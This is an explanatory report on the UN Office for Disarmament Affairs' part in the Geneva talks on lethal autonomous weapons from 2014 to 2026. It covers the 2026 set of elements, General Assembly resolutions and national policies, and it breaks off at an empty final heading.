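# The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs and autonomous weapons: its record and influence, 2014–2026

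## What is UNODA's part in the autonomous weapons talks?

The United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) is the part of the UN Secretariat that services disarmament meetings and advises the Secretary-General on weapons questions. Since 2014 its work has included autonomous weapons, which identify, select and attack targets without intervention by a human operator. One example would be a drone that a crew launches towards a stretch of road, and that then picks out a vehicle and strikes it without anyone approving the strike. Diplomats call such weapons lethal autonomous weapons systems, or LAWS. Countries already develop and use them, as The Express Tribune reported in *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

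The talks take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause needless suffering to soldiers or strike civilians indiscriminately. The convention itself mostly sets out how states join, meet and add to the treaty. The bans and restrictions on weapons are in separate protocols attached to it. UNODA lists five protocols, which cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosive remnants of war. A state that joins the convention must accept at least two of them. By March 2025, according to UNODA's *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW*, the convention had 128 parties, of which 111 had accepted the ban on blinding lasers and 99 the protocol on explosive remnants of war. A CCW treaty on autonomous weapons would most likely be a sixth protocol, and it would bind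 only the states that chose to join it.

Any party to the CCW may propose a new protocol at any time, but UNODA may not because it is not a party. Adopting a protocol requires consensus, which in the CCW means that no party objects, so a single delegation can block it. The chair reads out the proposal and, if no delegation raises its flag, declares it adopted without a vote.

In 2013 the parties agreed to hold informal expert meetings on LAWS, which ran from 2014 to 2016. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the parties set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) in 2016, and it has met every year since 2017. Despite its name, the group is open to all parties. Other states, international organisations and campaigners may attend as observers.

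### Who does what

UNODA prepares the meetings, circulates the documents and keeps the record. Most of this work falls to the CCW Implementation Support Unit, a very small team in UNODA's Geneva Branch that the CCW's parties created in 2009. States make every decision, and a diplomat from one of them chairs the GGE and writes the drafts. From 2024 to 2026 the chair was the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch.

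The CCW Implementation Support Unit has two posts, at the mid-level professional grades of P-3 and P-4, according to its annual report to the parties, *Rapport de l'Unité d'appui à l'application* (2025). For the two GGE sessions of 2025, the unit helped the chair prepare the agenda, the programme of work and the working documents. It advised him on substance as well as procedure, and supported many informal consultations during the sessions and four more between them. It also helped the chair of the 2024 meeting of parties draft a resolution on the CCW for the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament. This is the unit's own list of its tasks, and it does not show how often a chair took its advice.

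The unit also has some influence over who attends the talks. The CCW's Sponsorship Programme helps delegates attend, and the unit calls for candidates, seeks them out in under-represented regions and helps select them. In March and September 2025 it arranged for in den Bosch to brief the sponsored delegates on his draft. It also trains diplomats who are new to disarmament and writes letters urging states outside the convention to join.

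UNODA speaks more publicly through its head, Izumi Nakamitsu, the High Representative for Disarmament Affairs. A secretariat that serves all parties has to be careful about taking sides, but the High Representative can speak for the Secretary-General's position, and Nakamitsu does. In September 2026 a committee met to prepare the CCW's Review Conference, the main decision-making meeting that the parties normally hold every five years. In a video message to the committee, Nakamitsu reminded delegates that the Secretary-General and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) saw the conference as the clearest path to negotiating a legally binding instrument, and urged them "to seize this opportunity". The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, an unofficial transcript made by speech recognition, includes her message.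 UNODA also prepares the Secretary-General's reports to the General Assembly on autonomous weapons.

UNODA is separate from UNIDIR, the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, though readers often confuse the two. UNIDIR has its own director, who reports to the General Assembly, and its own Board of Trustees, which endorsed the *Report of the Director of the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research* (UNIDIR, 2026). It attends CCW meetings as an observer. During the GGE's last session, it ran four side events, outside the negotiation, on how the law of armed conflict would apply to LAWS in realistic battlefield scenarios. These events were workshops. The two bodies may be becoming less separate, as UNIDIR (2026) describes efforts under the UN's current reform programme to align its work more closely with UNODA's while preserving its research independence.

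### From a chair's draft to an adopted report

The report that the GGE adopted in September 2026 originated in 2023, when the parties told the group to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The group had to agree on what a possible instrument would contain, but leave open whether it would be a treaty. The CCW's *Final report* (2025), which reprints the mandate, shows that the group had ten meeting days a year and also needed consensus for its report.

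In den Bosch gave the group a first draft, the "rolling text", in 2024. He had built it from states' proposals, and he revised it after each round of talks. UNODA's part can be seen in the documents listed on its page for the 2026 sessions. They include a version of the rolling text dated 5 June, a draft final report of 7 July, the chair's new wording of 31 August for the paragraph describing what counts as LAWS, and a revised draft report of 3 September. The page also has the unit's other documents, such as notes telling delegations how to attend. The secretariat could help the chair with wording but had no power to keep that wording in the text.

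The group's last day was 4 September. According to the United Nations transcript, the chair, in den Bosch, read into the record how the group understood the paragraph on what counts as LAWS. Türkiye then said it would join consensus on the understanding that the text created no new legal obligations and should not become the basis for a binding instrument. It asked for this statement to appear in the record and on the convention's website, and in den Bosch agreed. He then "stopped the clock", which allows a meeting to continue past its closing time without officially exceeding it, and asked delegations to return at 7:30 p.m. They adopted the report that night.

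Up to that moment any party could have prevented adoption, and some seem to have used this to change the text. A state can shape a report without blocking it if the others believe it would. Austria told the preparatory committee a few days later, according to another United Nations transcript, that a few delegations had brought "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute and that important paragraphs were gone.

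The adopted report only recommended that the Review Conference endorse the elements and decide, again by consensus, what the group should do next. Any state could therefore block a decision at the conference too. In November 2026, the conference agreed to more talks without a firm commitment to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

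### How easily the talks stall

Any state can object to procedure as well as substance, because each meeting must first confirm its agenda and rules by consensus. Russia has done this repeatedly in a dispute over what observers may say. *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (Varella, 2024) reports that the parties met informally in November 2024 after Russia said it would accept the rules only with restrictions on observers. Varella writes for Reaching Critical Will, a campaign group with a stake in the matter, but official records show the same pattern at other meetings. A year later, the conference on the protocol for explosive remnants of war could neither adopt its agenda nor confirm its rules, according to its official report (CCW, 2025). In September 2026, Russia accepted the preparatory committee's rules on condition that observers made no accusations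 against states, and warned that otherwise the decision would be "null and void". The dispute then disrupted the Review Conference, according to *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (Arete News, 2026).

By 2025 few people wanted to chair such meetings. The Non-Aligned Movement, a grouping of mostly developing countries, was due to provide the chair for the parties' annual meeting that November. In September it told the Implementation Support Unit that it had no candidate, as did the Western and Eastern European groups. In October the Non-Aligned Movement nominated a Ugandan diplomat, Arthur Sewankambo Kafeero, on the understanding that the meeting would shrink from three days to one, hold no general debate and take only the decisions needed to keep the convention running in 2026. The parties approved this through a written procedure in which silence counts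 as consent.

According to Varella's *Report of the CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties* (2025), the meeting on 12 November lasted 31 minutes. Delegations had submitted nineteen working papers but debated none of them. One paper contained a joint statement, first delivered that September on behalf of 42 states, that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text. UNODA's page for the meeting lists a draft of the final report that was already in circulation on 7 November, five days before the meeting.

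Those 31 minutes were still enough to set the dates and cost estimates for the two GGE sessions of 2026 and for the Review Conference. Without those decisions, the group would have had no sessions in which to finish its report. But the conference still had no president. The Eastern European group gave up its turn, and the task of finding one passed to the Non-Aligned Movement, which again found nobody. The Western group nominated the Swiss disarmament ambassador only in June 2026, five months before the conference opened.

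Money is a lesser weakness, at least on the 2025 figures. The parties pay for the convention's meetings and the support unit through yearly contributions. By 31 August 2025 they had paid 91.4 per cent of the $1,362,200 invoiced for the year, according to the CCW Implementation Support Unit. They still owed about $117,000 for 2025 and $169,000 for earlier years. A reserve of $407,504, which states fund voluntarily, was enough to cover both debts but was less than a third of a year's invoices. The difficulty is mostly timing, since the unit needs cash at the start of the year and some parties pay late.

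Only three officers from UNODA's Geneva Branch ran the secretariat of the November 2025 meeting. The Secretary-General proposed cutting the UN's regular budget for 2026 by 15.1 per cent and the posts it funds by 18.8 per cent, according to IISD's *UN revises 2026 programme budget estimates responds to UN80 Initiative*. These figures are for the UN as a whole. The support unit's two posts do not depend on that budget, but the unit relies on the Geneva Branch for finance, logistics and personnel services, so cuts to the branch would affect it too.

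### How to judge the record

Diplomats tend to call any adopted document a success. Four tests give a better measure.

The first question is what text states agreed on, and whether it adds anything to the law that already binds them. The text's legal force is a separate question. Türkiye's statement shows that a state can accept every paragraph of a report and deny in the same speech that the report creates any duty.

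The third test, support, should consider which states back a text as well as how many. The Dutch foreign minister announced in September 2026 that 128 states had reached consensus, but 128 is the number of parties to the convention, and consensus requires only that no state present objects. At the November 2025 meeting, 85 of the 128 took part. A text may also have little effect if the states that build and use autonomous weapons don't support it, however many others do.

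The last test is whether states changed what they buy, what they permit their forces to do, and how they check new weapons before use. Such changes matter most to people whom autonomous weapons might harm, and they are the hardest to observe because armed forces publish little about them.

Even where a result passes some of these tests, it is hard to say how much of it UNODA brought about. Its advice to a chair is private, and the resulting draft carries the chair's name. Public thanks provide little evidence, because delegates thank the secretariat at the end of almost every UN meeting. In den Bosch thanked his own team, the support unit and UNODA, while the ICRC credited him, his team and the unit with creating the conditions for consensus. The Dutch minister credited the Netherlands. The effect of advocacy is also hard to judge. Austria told the preparatory committee that it heeded the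 Secretary-General's call for negotiations, but it had wanted a treaty for years and would probably have asked for one anyway.

Comparing meetings gives somewhat stronger evidence. The same support unit served the November 2025 conference that could not agree on an agenda and the GGE that adopted a full report ten months later. Because the secretariat was much the same both times, the different outcomes must be due mainly to the states and perhaps to the chair. The GGE may still have needed the unit's work to get as far as it did.

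## What have the Geneva talks agreed since 2014?

Since the talks began, the CCW's parties have agreed on two main texts about autonomous weapons: eleven short Guiding Principles in 2019 and a much longer and more detailed set of elements in September 2026. Neither is legally binding, and only the 2026 text describes the weapons it covers.

### From discussion to principles

The informal meetings of 2014 to 2016 had a mandate only "to discuss the questions related to emerging technologies" in this field, according to Digital Watch, and the states attending negotiated no rules. The GGE that followed could adopt conclusions. At its first session, in November 2017, it concluded that international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, applies fully to every weapon, including any LAWS. It also concluded that states remain responsible for the weapons they deploy in war, according to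 Digital Watch's *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems concludes first meeting*.

These conclusions became the Guiding Principles. The United Nations' *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018) listed ten possible principles. In 2019 the group added one on the interaction between people and machines, and the parties endorsed all eleven that November.

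Several of the principles restate duties that states already had. IHL applies to LAWS, and people stay responsible for decisions to use weapons because nobody can hold a machine accountable. States must keep such systems within a responsible human chain of command, and a state that develops or buys a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use. Other principles advise states to guard against hacking and against terrorist groups acquiring the weapons, to assess risks during design and testing, and to consider whether the technology could help soldiers obey the law. The rest concern the talks themselves. States should not describe machines as if they were people or hamper peaceful uses of autonomy, and they should regard the CCW as a suitable place to discuss the subject.

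The principle added in 2019 came closest to a rule on human control, but it let the amount of human involvement depend on the setting and the weapon's capabilities. Suppose a commander sends a weapon to patrol a valley for a day and attack any armoured vehicle it detects. Under the principles, the commander remains responsible for the result, but there is no rule on whether a day is too long or whether someone must approve each strike. The principles also do not define LAWS or ban any type of them. The former US deputy defence secretary Robert Work wrote in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021) that the lack of an agreed definition had hampered the talks.

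### From principles to a draft

The Review Conference of December 2021 did little more than extend the discussions. The GGE had not agreed on any substantive recommendations for the conference, and the parties gave the group ten more meeting days in 2022 to consider proposals and work out "possible measures". The United Nations' *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022) opens with that decision.

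In 2023 the group went further, concluding that states must meet their legal obligations throughout a weapon's life cycle, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report* (2023). It also recommended that states limit, where necessary, the types of target a system may attack and the duration, area and scale of its operation. In den Bosch later included these limits in his own draft. In November 2023 the parties gave the group its mandate to formulate a set of elements.

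The sections of the rolling text, which Reaching Critical Will (2025) describes as "boxes", covered the definition, the applicable law, prohibitions and human control, precautions over a weapon's life cycle, and accountability. Progress was slow at first. In September 2024, Varella judged in *The Minority Wins Again at the CCW* (2024) that the group "couldn't be further away" from a meaningful outcome.

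Two months later it provisionally agreed on a definition, which the Congressional Research Service (2025) reprinted, covering systems that "identify and/or select" a target and then engage (attack) it. The 18 December 2025 version of GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) no longer includes "and/or", so a weapon must identify, select and engage a target without human intervention to meet the definition. This excludes, for instance, a weapon that detects possible targets and attacks on its own once a person has picked one of them.

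Robert in den Bosch put the latest version into the conclusions of a draft final report in July 2026. A United Nations transcript from March shows that he had considered annexing it instead, as the group did with the Guiding Principles.

### What the 2026 report contains

The report adopted on 4 September 2026, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, begins its set of elements with paragraph 25, on what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS). As quoted in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), an article on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law, the paragraph describes weapons and technological components "operating together" that are "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target". The system must be able to attack in a way that "results in loss of life" and do so "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

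The words about loss of life were a late compromise. The December text mentioned death only to clarify that a weapon is still a LAWS when used to injure people or destroy objects. On the morning of 31 August, the United States wanted "lethal force" in the main definition (United Nations, 2026, morning transcript). That afternoon, Panama objected that IHL also protects civilians from injury and their property from damage (United Nations, 2026, afternoon transcript).

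The final wording includes loss of life, but the test is whether a system can cause it. According to the United Nations transcript of the last day, In den Bosch read into the record that neither what a system was designed for nor its primary function matters. A munition that can kill therefore counts even if its owner intends to use it only against unmanned radar stations.

The table compares this and other provisions at three stages. Entries marked 3 September describe the chair's revised draft from the day before adoption.

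| Provision | December 2025 | July 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link between weapon and components | "functionally integrated combination" | "functionally integrated technological components" | "operating together" |
| Exclusion where personnel choose the target | None | "specific target or group of targets" | "specific target or specific group of targets" |
| Making and transferring LAWS that cannot comply with IHL | States "shall refrain" | Paragraph still present | No paragraph (3 September) |
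| Limit on what forces may target | "military objects" | None | No limit among the announced changes (3 September) |
| Predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability | No such requirement | New requirement | Requirement kept, with explanations (3 September) |

The prohibitions largely apply existing law to these weapons. The December text prohibited LAWS that cause unnecessary suffering, are inherently indiscriminate, or cannot be used lawfully for some other reason. It also prohibited using LAWS whose effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as IHL requires. A commander therefore has to judge before an attack whether the weapon's effects can be anticipated and limited. If engineers have tested a munition's recognition software only in open desert, the commander may have no sound basis for predicting what it will strike in a town. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the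 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) called this prohibition essential. The July draft retained it, and in den Bosch announced no change to it on 3 September.

He removed a paragraph on supply. Under the December version, states were to refrain from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring LAWS that could not comply with IHL, except in small numbers for training and countermeasures. According to the United Nations (2026) transcript for 3 September, in den Bosch explained that some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" risked weakening duties that states already had. Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted the deletion but accepted it. The loss was substantial because the remaining prohibitions concern the use of LAWS, whereas many disarmament treaties also restrict production and trade.

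Human control took up much of the final week. The December text required "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and listed five measures to achieve it:

- People in a responsible chain of command should assess what the law requires.
- Limits on target types, duration, area and number of attacks should keep the effects foreseeable.
- The system should not be able to change its mission significantly without human intervention.
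- Operators should be able to deactivate it in time, or it should disable itself.
- Forces should use it only inside a defined perimeter and "restrict their use to military objects".

The July draft no longer had the limit to military targets. The ICRC describes this as a limit to "military objectives by nature", but the wording in the December paragraph it cites is "military objects". IHL allows attacks on things that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships, and on civilian things that have become military targets through their use, such as a bus carrying soldiers. The ICRC points out that the bus may be back in civilian service by the time an autonomous weapon strikes. A limit to "military objectives by nature" would rule out that attack. A limit to "military objects" might not, because the phrase is not a standard legal term and a lawyer could argue that it includes the bus.

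In den Bosch also narrowed the body of law that human control is meant to uphold. In December the wording was "international law, in particular IHL". Türkiye complained on 31 August that this covered more than the law that governs combat, and the revised draft instead used a phrase from the convention's preamble. When in den Bosch presented the adopted report to the preparatory committee, he spoke of "international law applicable in armed conflict", according to the United Nations transcript. The narrower wording gives less support to anyone who wants to extend the text to policing, where human rights law sets stricter limits on force.

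The provisions on testing became more detailed. The December text recommended realistic simulations and training for commanders and operators. The July draft added that functions for finding and attacking targets should be adequately predictable and reliable. It also required traceability and explainability, so that people can follow what a system did and why. Mexico argued on 2 September that tests should reflect the unpredictability of real combat, as the United Nations' *6th Meeting* (2026) records. The next day, Robert in den Bosch kept the requirement and explained its terms, but he softened a related one so that states would only have to ensure that people are able to understand a weapon's capabilities, not that they actually do.

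The wording on legal reviews, in which a state checks whether it could lawfully use a new weapon, became stronger, from "should" in December to "must" by the last day. The Guiding Principles had already used "must" for the same duty in 2019, so this is a smaller advance than it looks. The duty comes from Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the protection of war victims to which neither Türkiye nor the United States is a party.

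The final elements deal with accountability. In the December text, states and individuals remain responsible for their decisions about LAWS, and states must ensure individual accountability, suppress violations and investigate incidents. On 3 September, the chair, Robert in den Bosch, cut what appears to be the paragraph on investigations to its essence, "without dictating or interfering in internal matters".

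### Testing the definition on a tank column

For example, a munition might circle over a battlefield and dive onto any tank it finds within a ten-kilometre square set by an officer. The officer has chosen the class of target, but the munition determines which objects are tanks and which one to strike. Under the chair's recorded understanding, this munition is a lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS).

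Now suppose the officer sees ten tanks beside a bridge on a drone's video feed and sends the same munition against them. Subparagraph (a) excludes a system when the personnel responsible for the attack choose the specific target or specific group of targets. As an example of such a group, In den Bosch gave "a particular formation that the personnel identified". On his reading, the munition falls outside the characterization even if it selects which of the ten tanks to hit.

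That answer is weaker once the tanks move. Half an hour later, some may have left and another unit's tanks may have arrived. A munition that recognises tanks by their shape cannot tell the officer's ten from any others, so in practice it is again choosing within a class. Ireland called the exclusion a loophole because the officer's assessment becomes less reliable the longer the weapon operates. Brazil proposed tying the exclusion to the time and circumstances of the attack. Bangladesh preferred "a group of specific targets", which would have required a person to pick each tank. In den Bosch had deliberately put "specific" before "group", and that wording stayed.

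The exclusion also fits poorly with the rest of paragraph 25, because it depends on the order a munition receives, while the munition's capabilities stay the same from one attack to the next. The same munition could therefore be a LAWS in one attack and not in another. A cautious state would test and review it as a LAWS, because nobody can know in advance which orders it will receive. The chair's statement, an oral explanation that is not part of the paragraph, does not require this. IHL governs both attacks, as France noted of excluded systems, so the classification affects only whether the report's additional measures apply.

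### How far does the agreement go?

Aurel Sari, an international lawyer at the University of Exeter, considers the characterization a mixed success. In an article for EJIL: Talk!, he questions the change from "functionally integrated" to "operating together", which in den Bosch said left the meaning intact. Sari argues that under the old wording, a component belonged to the system only if the weapon needed it to work. A military weather station may send data to a missile battery, but the battery can fire without it, so the station would not have been part of the system.

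The new wording is looser. In a network where several sensors can find a target and several weapons can strike it, the combination may change with each attack, so nobody can list its parts in advance. Because the characterization depends on capability, a state might even have to conduct a legal review of a sensor just because it could feed information to an autonomous weapon.

Sari worries that paragraph 25 may cover too much, while Ireland worried that it excludes too much. Both may be right, since Sari's concern is about a system's components and Ireland's is about its targets. Neither problem has to prevent negotiations, because subparagraph (c) leaves room for later changes and Ireland itself thought it futile to look for a watertight definition beforehand.

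The lack of a ban on targeting people is a more serious gap. In August, the ICRC proposed prohibiting LAWS "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact" of a person. It finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such weapons would not create a significant risk of unlawful killing, because they would have to spare civilians and wounded or surrendering soldiers. It also fears that police would use them and armed groups would acquire them. Sri Lanka and the Holy See asked for similar bans on 31 August. In den Bosch listed no such ban among his changes three days later, and his summary of the adopted report does not include one.

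The report's legal effect is also smaller than its mandatory wording suggests. In its last-day statement, Türkiye said that "must" reflects existing obligations and applies to each state only to the extent of its own obligations. It denied that paragraphs on prohibitions, legal reviews and accountability express settled customary law, which can bind states that have joined no treaty on the subject. Other states may read the report differently, but France and Portugal, which supported the text, had also stressed that it was not a treaty. Türkiye's statement mainly protects it against anyone who later cites the report as proof of a general rule.

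Russia, too, joined the consensus without changing its position. It told the preparatory committee that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions and that each state should decide how to exercise human control. The 2026 report's additions to the Guiding Principles are therefore mostly practical. It describes the weapons and explains fairly specifically what control and testing could involve.

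Human Rights Watch argues in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the report from the talks is a sufficient foundation for negotiating a treaty, although it does not fully reflect the progress made. The ICRC had reached the same view of the July draft, despite the gaps it identified. As a judgement about content, this is reasonable, because negotiators would start from agreed wording on most of the main subjects. But Türkiye opposed using the text as a basis for negotiations and accepted the wording only as a "technical reference". The report allows for either use, because its recommendation to endorse the elements is "without prejudice to the result of future discussions", a phrase that Türkiye had insisted on keeping.

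## What have UN resolutions added, and have they changed what states do?

Between 2023 and 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted three resolutions on autonomous weapons, each with more than 150 votes in favour. A fourth text passed a vote in October 2026. The resolutions led to a report by the Secretary-General and a short round of talks in New York, while a separate series of resolutions opened a wider debate on military AI. There is little evidence that any of this changed how armed forces develop or use autonomous weapons.

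### Why states took the issue to New York

A single delegation can block a decision in Geneva, but the General Assembly votes, so a majority can adopt a resolution despite any objections. However, the resolution is only a recommendation, even for the states that voted for it.

The UN General Assembly also includes more countries, as more than 60 of its 193 members have not joined the CCW. In its 2024 resolution, the Assembly referred to its "near universal membership and wide substantive scope". The CCW deals with armed conflict, while the Assembly can also discuss policing, arms races and the spread of weapons to armed groups. In its 2025 resolution, for instance, the Assembly affirmed that human rights law applies to autonomous weapons. The GGE's chair later chose narrower wording for the provisions on human control.

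Supporters of a treaty first showed how many they were at the Assembly in October 2022, when 70 states made a joint statement. Stop Killer Robots, a campaign coalition, called it the largest cross-regional statement in UN discussions of the subject, in *70 states deliver joint statement on autonomous weapons systems*. A year later, Austria proposed the first resolution. Russia objected that it would undermine the CCW, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2023).

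### What the Assembly voted for

The First Committee votes on a draft resolution in October or November, and the full Assembly, known as the plenary, usually votes on it in December. The same 193 states can vote both times, but the totals differ because some delegations are absent. The table gives votes in favour, votes against and abstentions.

| Resolution | Main request | First Committee | Plenary |
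|---|---|---|---|
| 78/241 (2023) | A report by the Secretary-General on states' views | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 |
| 79/62 (2024) | Informal consultations in New York in 2025 | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 |
| 80/57 (2025) | Completion of the GGE's set of elements | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 |

Austria had 42 co-sponsors for the 2023 text, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur action treaty* (2024). Belarus, India, Mali and Russia voted against it in the plenary. In 2024, India abstained and North Korea joined Belarus and Russia in opposing the resolution. Fifteen states abstained, including China, Iran, Israel and Türkiye, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre. Ukraine and five NATO members on the alliance's eastern side (Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Romania) were also among them.

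The most important change came in 2025, when the United States, which had supported the 2024 resolution, joined Russia in voting against. The General Assembly's online record of that year's plenary vote lists Russia and China as additional sponsors. This is probably a cataloguing error, because the list also includes five countries, among them Mexico and the Philippines, that had already sponsored the draft in committee.

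The 2023 plenary vote took place three days before Christmas, and 152 states voted in favour, twelve fewer than in committee. In 2024 the plenary total was 166, which was higher than in committee because Botswana, the Central African Republic, Congo, Eswatini and Grenada added their votes, as *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA* explains. The rise from 152 to 166 therefore does not mean that fourteen governments changed their minds.

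Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reports 163 votes in favour in October 2026. Given the date, this must be a First Committee result, so the comparable figure for 2025 is the committee's 156 votes, not the plenary's 164. The number is the campaign's own but is plausible. It would mean that support recovered from its 2025 low to about where it began.

### How much does a yes vote commit a state to?

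A yes vote commits a state to very little. The UN General Assembly's resolution *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) calls on the CCW's parties to work towards completing the set of elements "with a view to future negotiations", but it neither sets a date for negotiations nor requests that they begin. The Assembly only "noted" the Secretary-General's calls for a binding treaty that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest.

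Stop Killer Robots called this "extremely disappointing" in *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025), though it recognised that the sponsors were trying to support the GGE without prejudging its outcome. The sponsors probably also wanted to keep their majority. A state that doubts the need for a treaty can vote for more discussion, but would find it harder to support a demand for negotiations.

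Fewer states support the more demanding step of negotiating on the basis of the GGE's draft. The number ready to do so rose from 42 in September 2025 to more than 70 a year later, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). This increase took place in Geneva while the Assembly's vote hardly moved, but the total is still less than half the number of states that vote for the resolutions.

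The 2025 resolution contributed little to the GGE's report, because the group already had a mandate to finish its work by 2026. The vote may have made blocking the report more embarrassing, but the United States and Russia had both opposed the resolution, and neither blocked the report.

### The Secretary-General's report and the New York talks

In its 2023 resolution, the Assembly asked the Secretary-General to seek the views of member and observer states and to invite comments from international organisations, the ICRC, campaigners, scientists and industry. UNODA collected and summarised the submissions and prepared the report (A/79/88), which the Secretary-General issued in the summer of 2024 with the states' replies in an annex.

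The replies showed broad agreement that IHL applies to autonomous weapons and that people must remain responsible for using them. States disagreed about whether existing law was enough. The Secretary-General ended the report by repeating his call for a treaty by 2026. He said it should prohibit weapons that operate without human control or oversight and that cannot be used in line with IHL, and regulate all other autonomous weapons. He had set that deadline in July 2023, months before the Assembly asked for the report, so his conclusion cannot have come from the replies.

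UNODA added to the UN's record the views of governments that have no vote in the CCW, along with concerns that the CCW rarely discusses. Writing the summary also gave UNODA some influence, since it could choose which points to group together and which to put first. But states did not negotiate the report, and none has to accept its conclusions.

In 2024 the Assembly went further and ordered talks, which Klare (2024), in *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions*, described as informal consultations among member states and non-governmental organisations. Human Rights Watch welcomed "a new forum under UN auspices" in *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024). According to Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024), these would be the first talks in New York to include all states. Countries outside the CCW, which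 could only observe the GGE, would take part as equals.

The consultations took place over two days in May 2025, and 96 states attended, according to Stop Killer Robots. That was 11 more than the number of parties at the CCW's annual meeting that November. The participants had no mandate to agree on a text. In its next resolution, the Assembly expressed appreciation for the consultations and encouraged states to "conduct further exchanges", but it scheduled no more consultations.

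### Military AI beyond weapons

Armed forces also use AI to sort intelligence, plan supply routes and advise commanders. The Assembly deals with these uses in a separate series of resolutions, which the Netherlands and South Korea began in 2024 with resolution 79/239. In it, the Assembly affirmed that international law applies throughout the life cycle of military AI and asked the Secretary-General for a report. The plenary adopted it by 159 votes to 2, with North Korea and Russia against. UNODA again gathered submissions, and the Secretary-General published the report, A/80/78, in June 2025. States described possible benefits, such as better protection of civilians, and risks, such as faster escalation.

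The follow-up resolution passed the First Committee in November 2025 by 166 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against it (Klare 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). The American delegation had supported the 2024 text but now saw a risk of "centralized control over a critical technology". Klare connects the change to President Trump's aim of winning a race for dominance in AI. The resolution called for much the same kind of discussion as before, so the change of administration explains the American reversal better than anything in the text.

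The resolution provided for a three-day meeting of states in 2026 and gave UNODA the job of summarising it for the Assembly that autumn. This role is more visible than the one UNODA has in the GGE, and it comes with less pressure to find agreement because a summary can record opposing views.

A second resolution in 2025 dealt with AI in the systems that command nuclear weapons. It encouraged states to study the risks together and called on nuclear-armed states to keep people in ultimate control of the weapons' use. The First Committee approved it by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions, according to Klare. The United States voted against it there. The plenary vote was 118 to 9, and the United Nations named France, Israel, North Korea and Russia among the opponents. Support was therefore weakest among the nuclear-armed states, whose conduct the resolution was meant to influence.

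The Security Council also debated AI in September 2025 and technological change in conflict in November 2026. At the second debate, the ICRC's president argued that no weapon or method of war should put the conduct of hostilities beyond human control (Spoljaric, 2026). Unlike the Assembly, the Council can adopt binding decisions, but the United States and Russia can each veto them.

### Two efforts outside the UN

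The Netherlands and South Korea had also started the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which first met in The Hague in 2023. At the Seoul summit in 2024, about 60 countries, including the United States but not China, endorsed a non-binding "blueprint for action". At the third summit, in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the final declaration, and neither the United States nor China was among them.

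The United States launched its own Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and more than 50 states joined. It is not legally binding either, but its content is closer to a working policy. Governments that endorse it agree to review weapons for legality, have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, test systems thoroughly and be able to switch off those that behave in unintended ways.

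The UN track therefore reaches almost three times as many states, and it gives those with little military AI a say in how others use it. Governments that endorse the Political Declaration take on more, because it concerns what their own forces will do. Neither effort has brought in Russia, and neither has a way to check whether members keep their word.

### Have national policies changed?

The US Department of Defense issued the best-known national policy, Directive 3000.09, in 2012, two years before the first meeting in Geneva. It requires designs that allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before forces receive them. The department updated the directive in January 2023, ten months before the First Committee voted on its first resolution on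 autonomous weapons. The United States would have had such a policy without the Assembly. The directive may even have influenced the GGE, whose draft of December 2025 used similar wording.

Legal reviews of new weapons raise a similar problem, because many states had a treaty duty to conduct them long before the talks began. A defence ministry that now cites the Guiding Principles when describing its reviews may only be adding a reference to something it already did. Stronger evidence of influence would be a ministry citing a UN text as its reason for introducing a new test, refusing a purchase or limiting where forces could use a weapon. No well-documented case of this kind stands out among the major military powers.

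The voting record also suggests that states' policies shape their votes more than the votes shape their policies. In early 2024, Human Rights Watch listed China, India, Iran, Israel and Türkiye as investing heavily in military AI for autonomous weapons. All five abstained on the resolution that December. Ukraine and the five eastern NATO members may have abstained because they expect to need such weapons against Russia. A vote in favour does not prove restraint, since the United States supported the 2024 resolution while continuing to develop autonomous systems.

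### What is happening on the battlefield?

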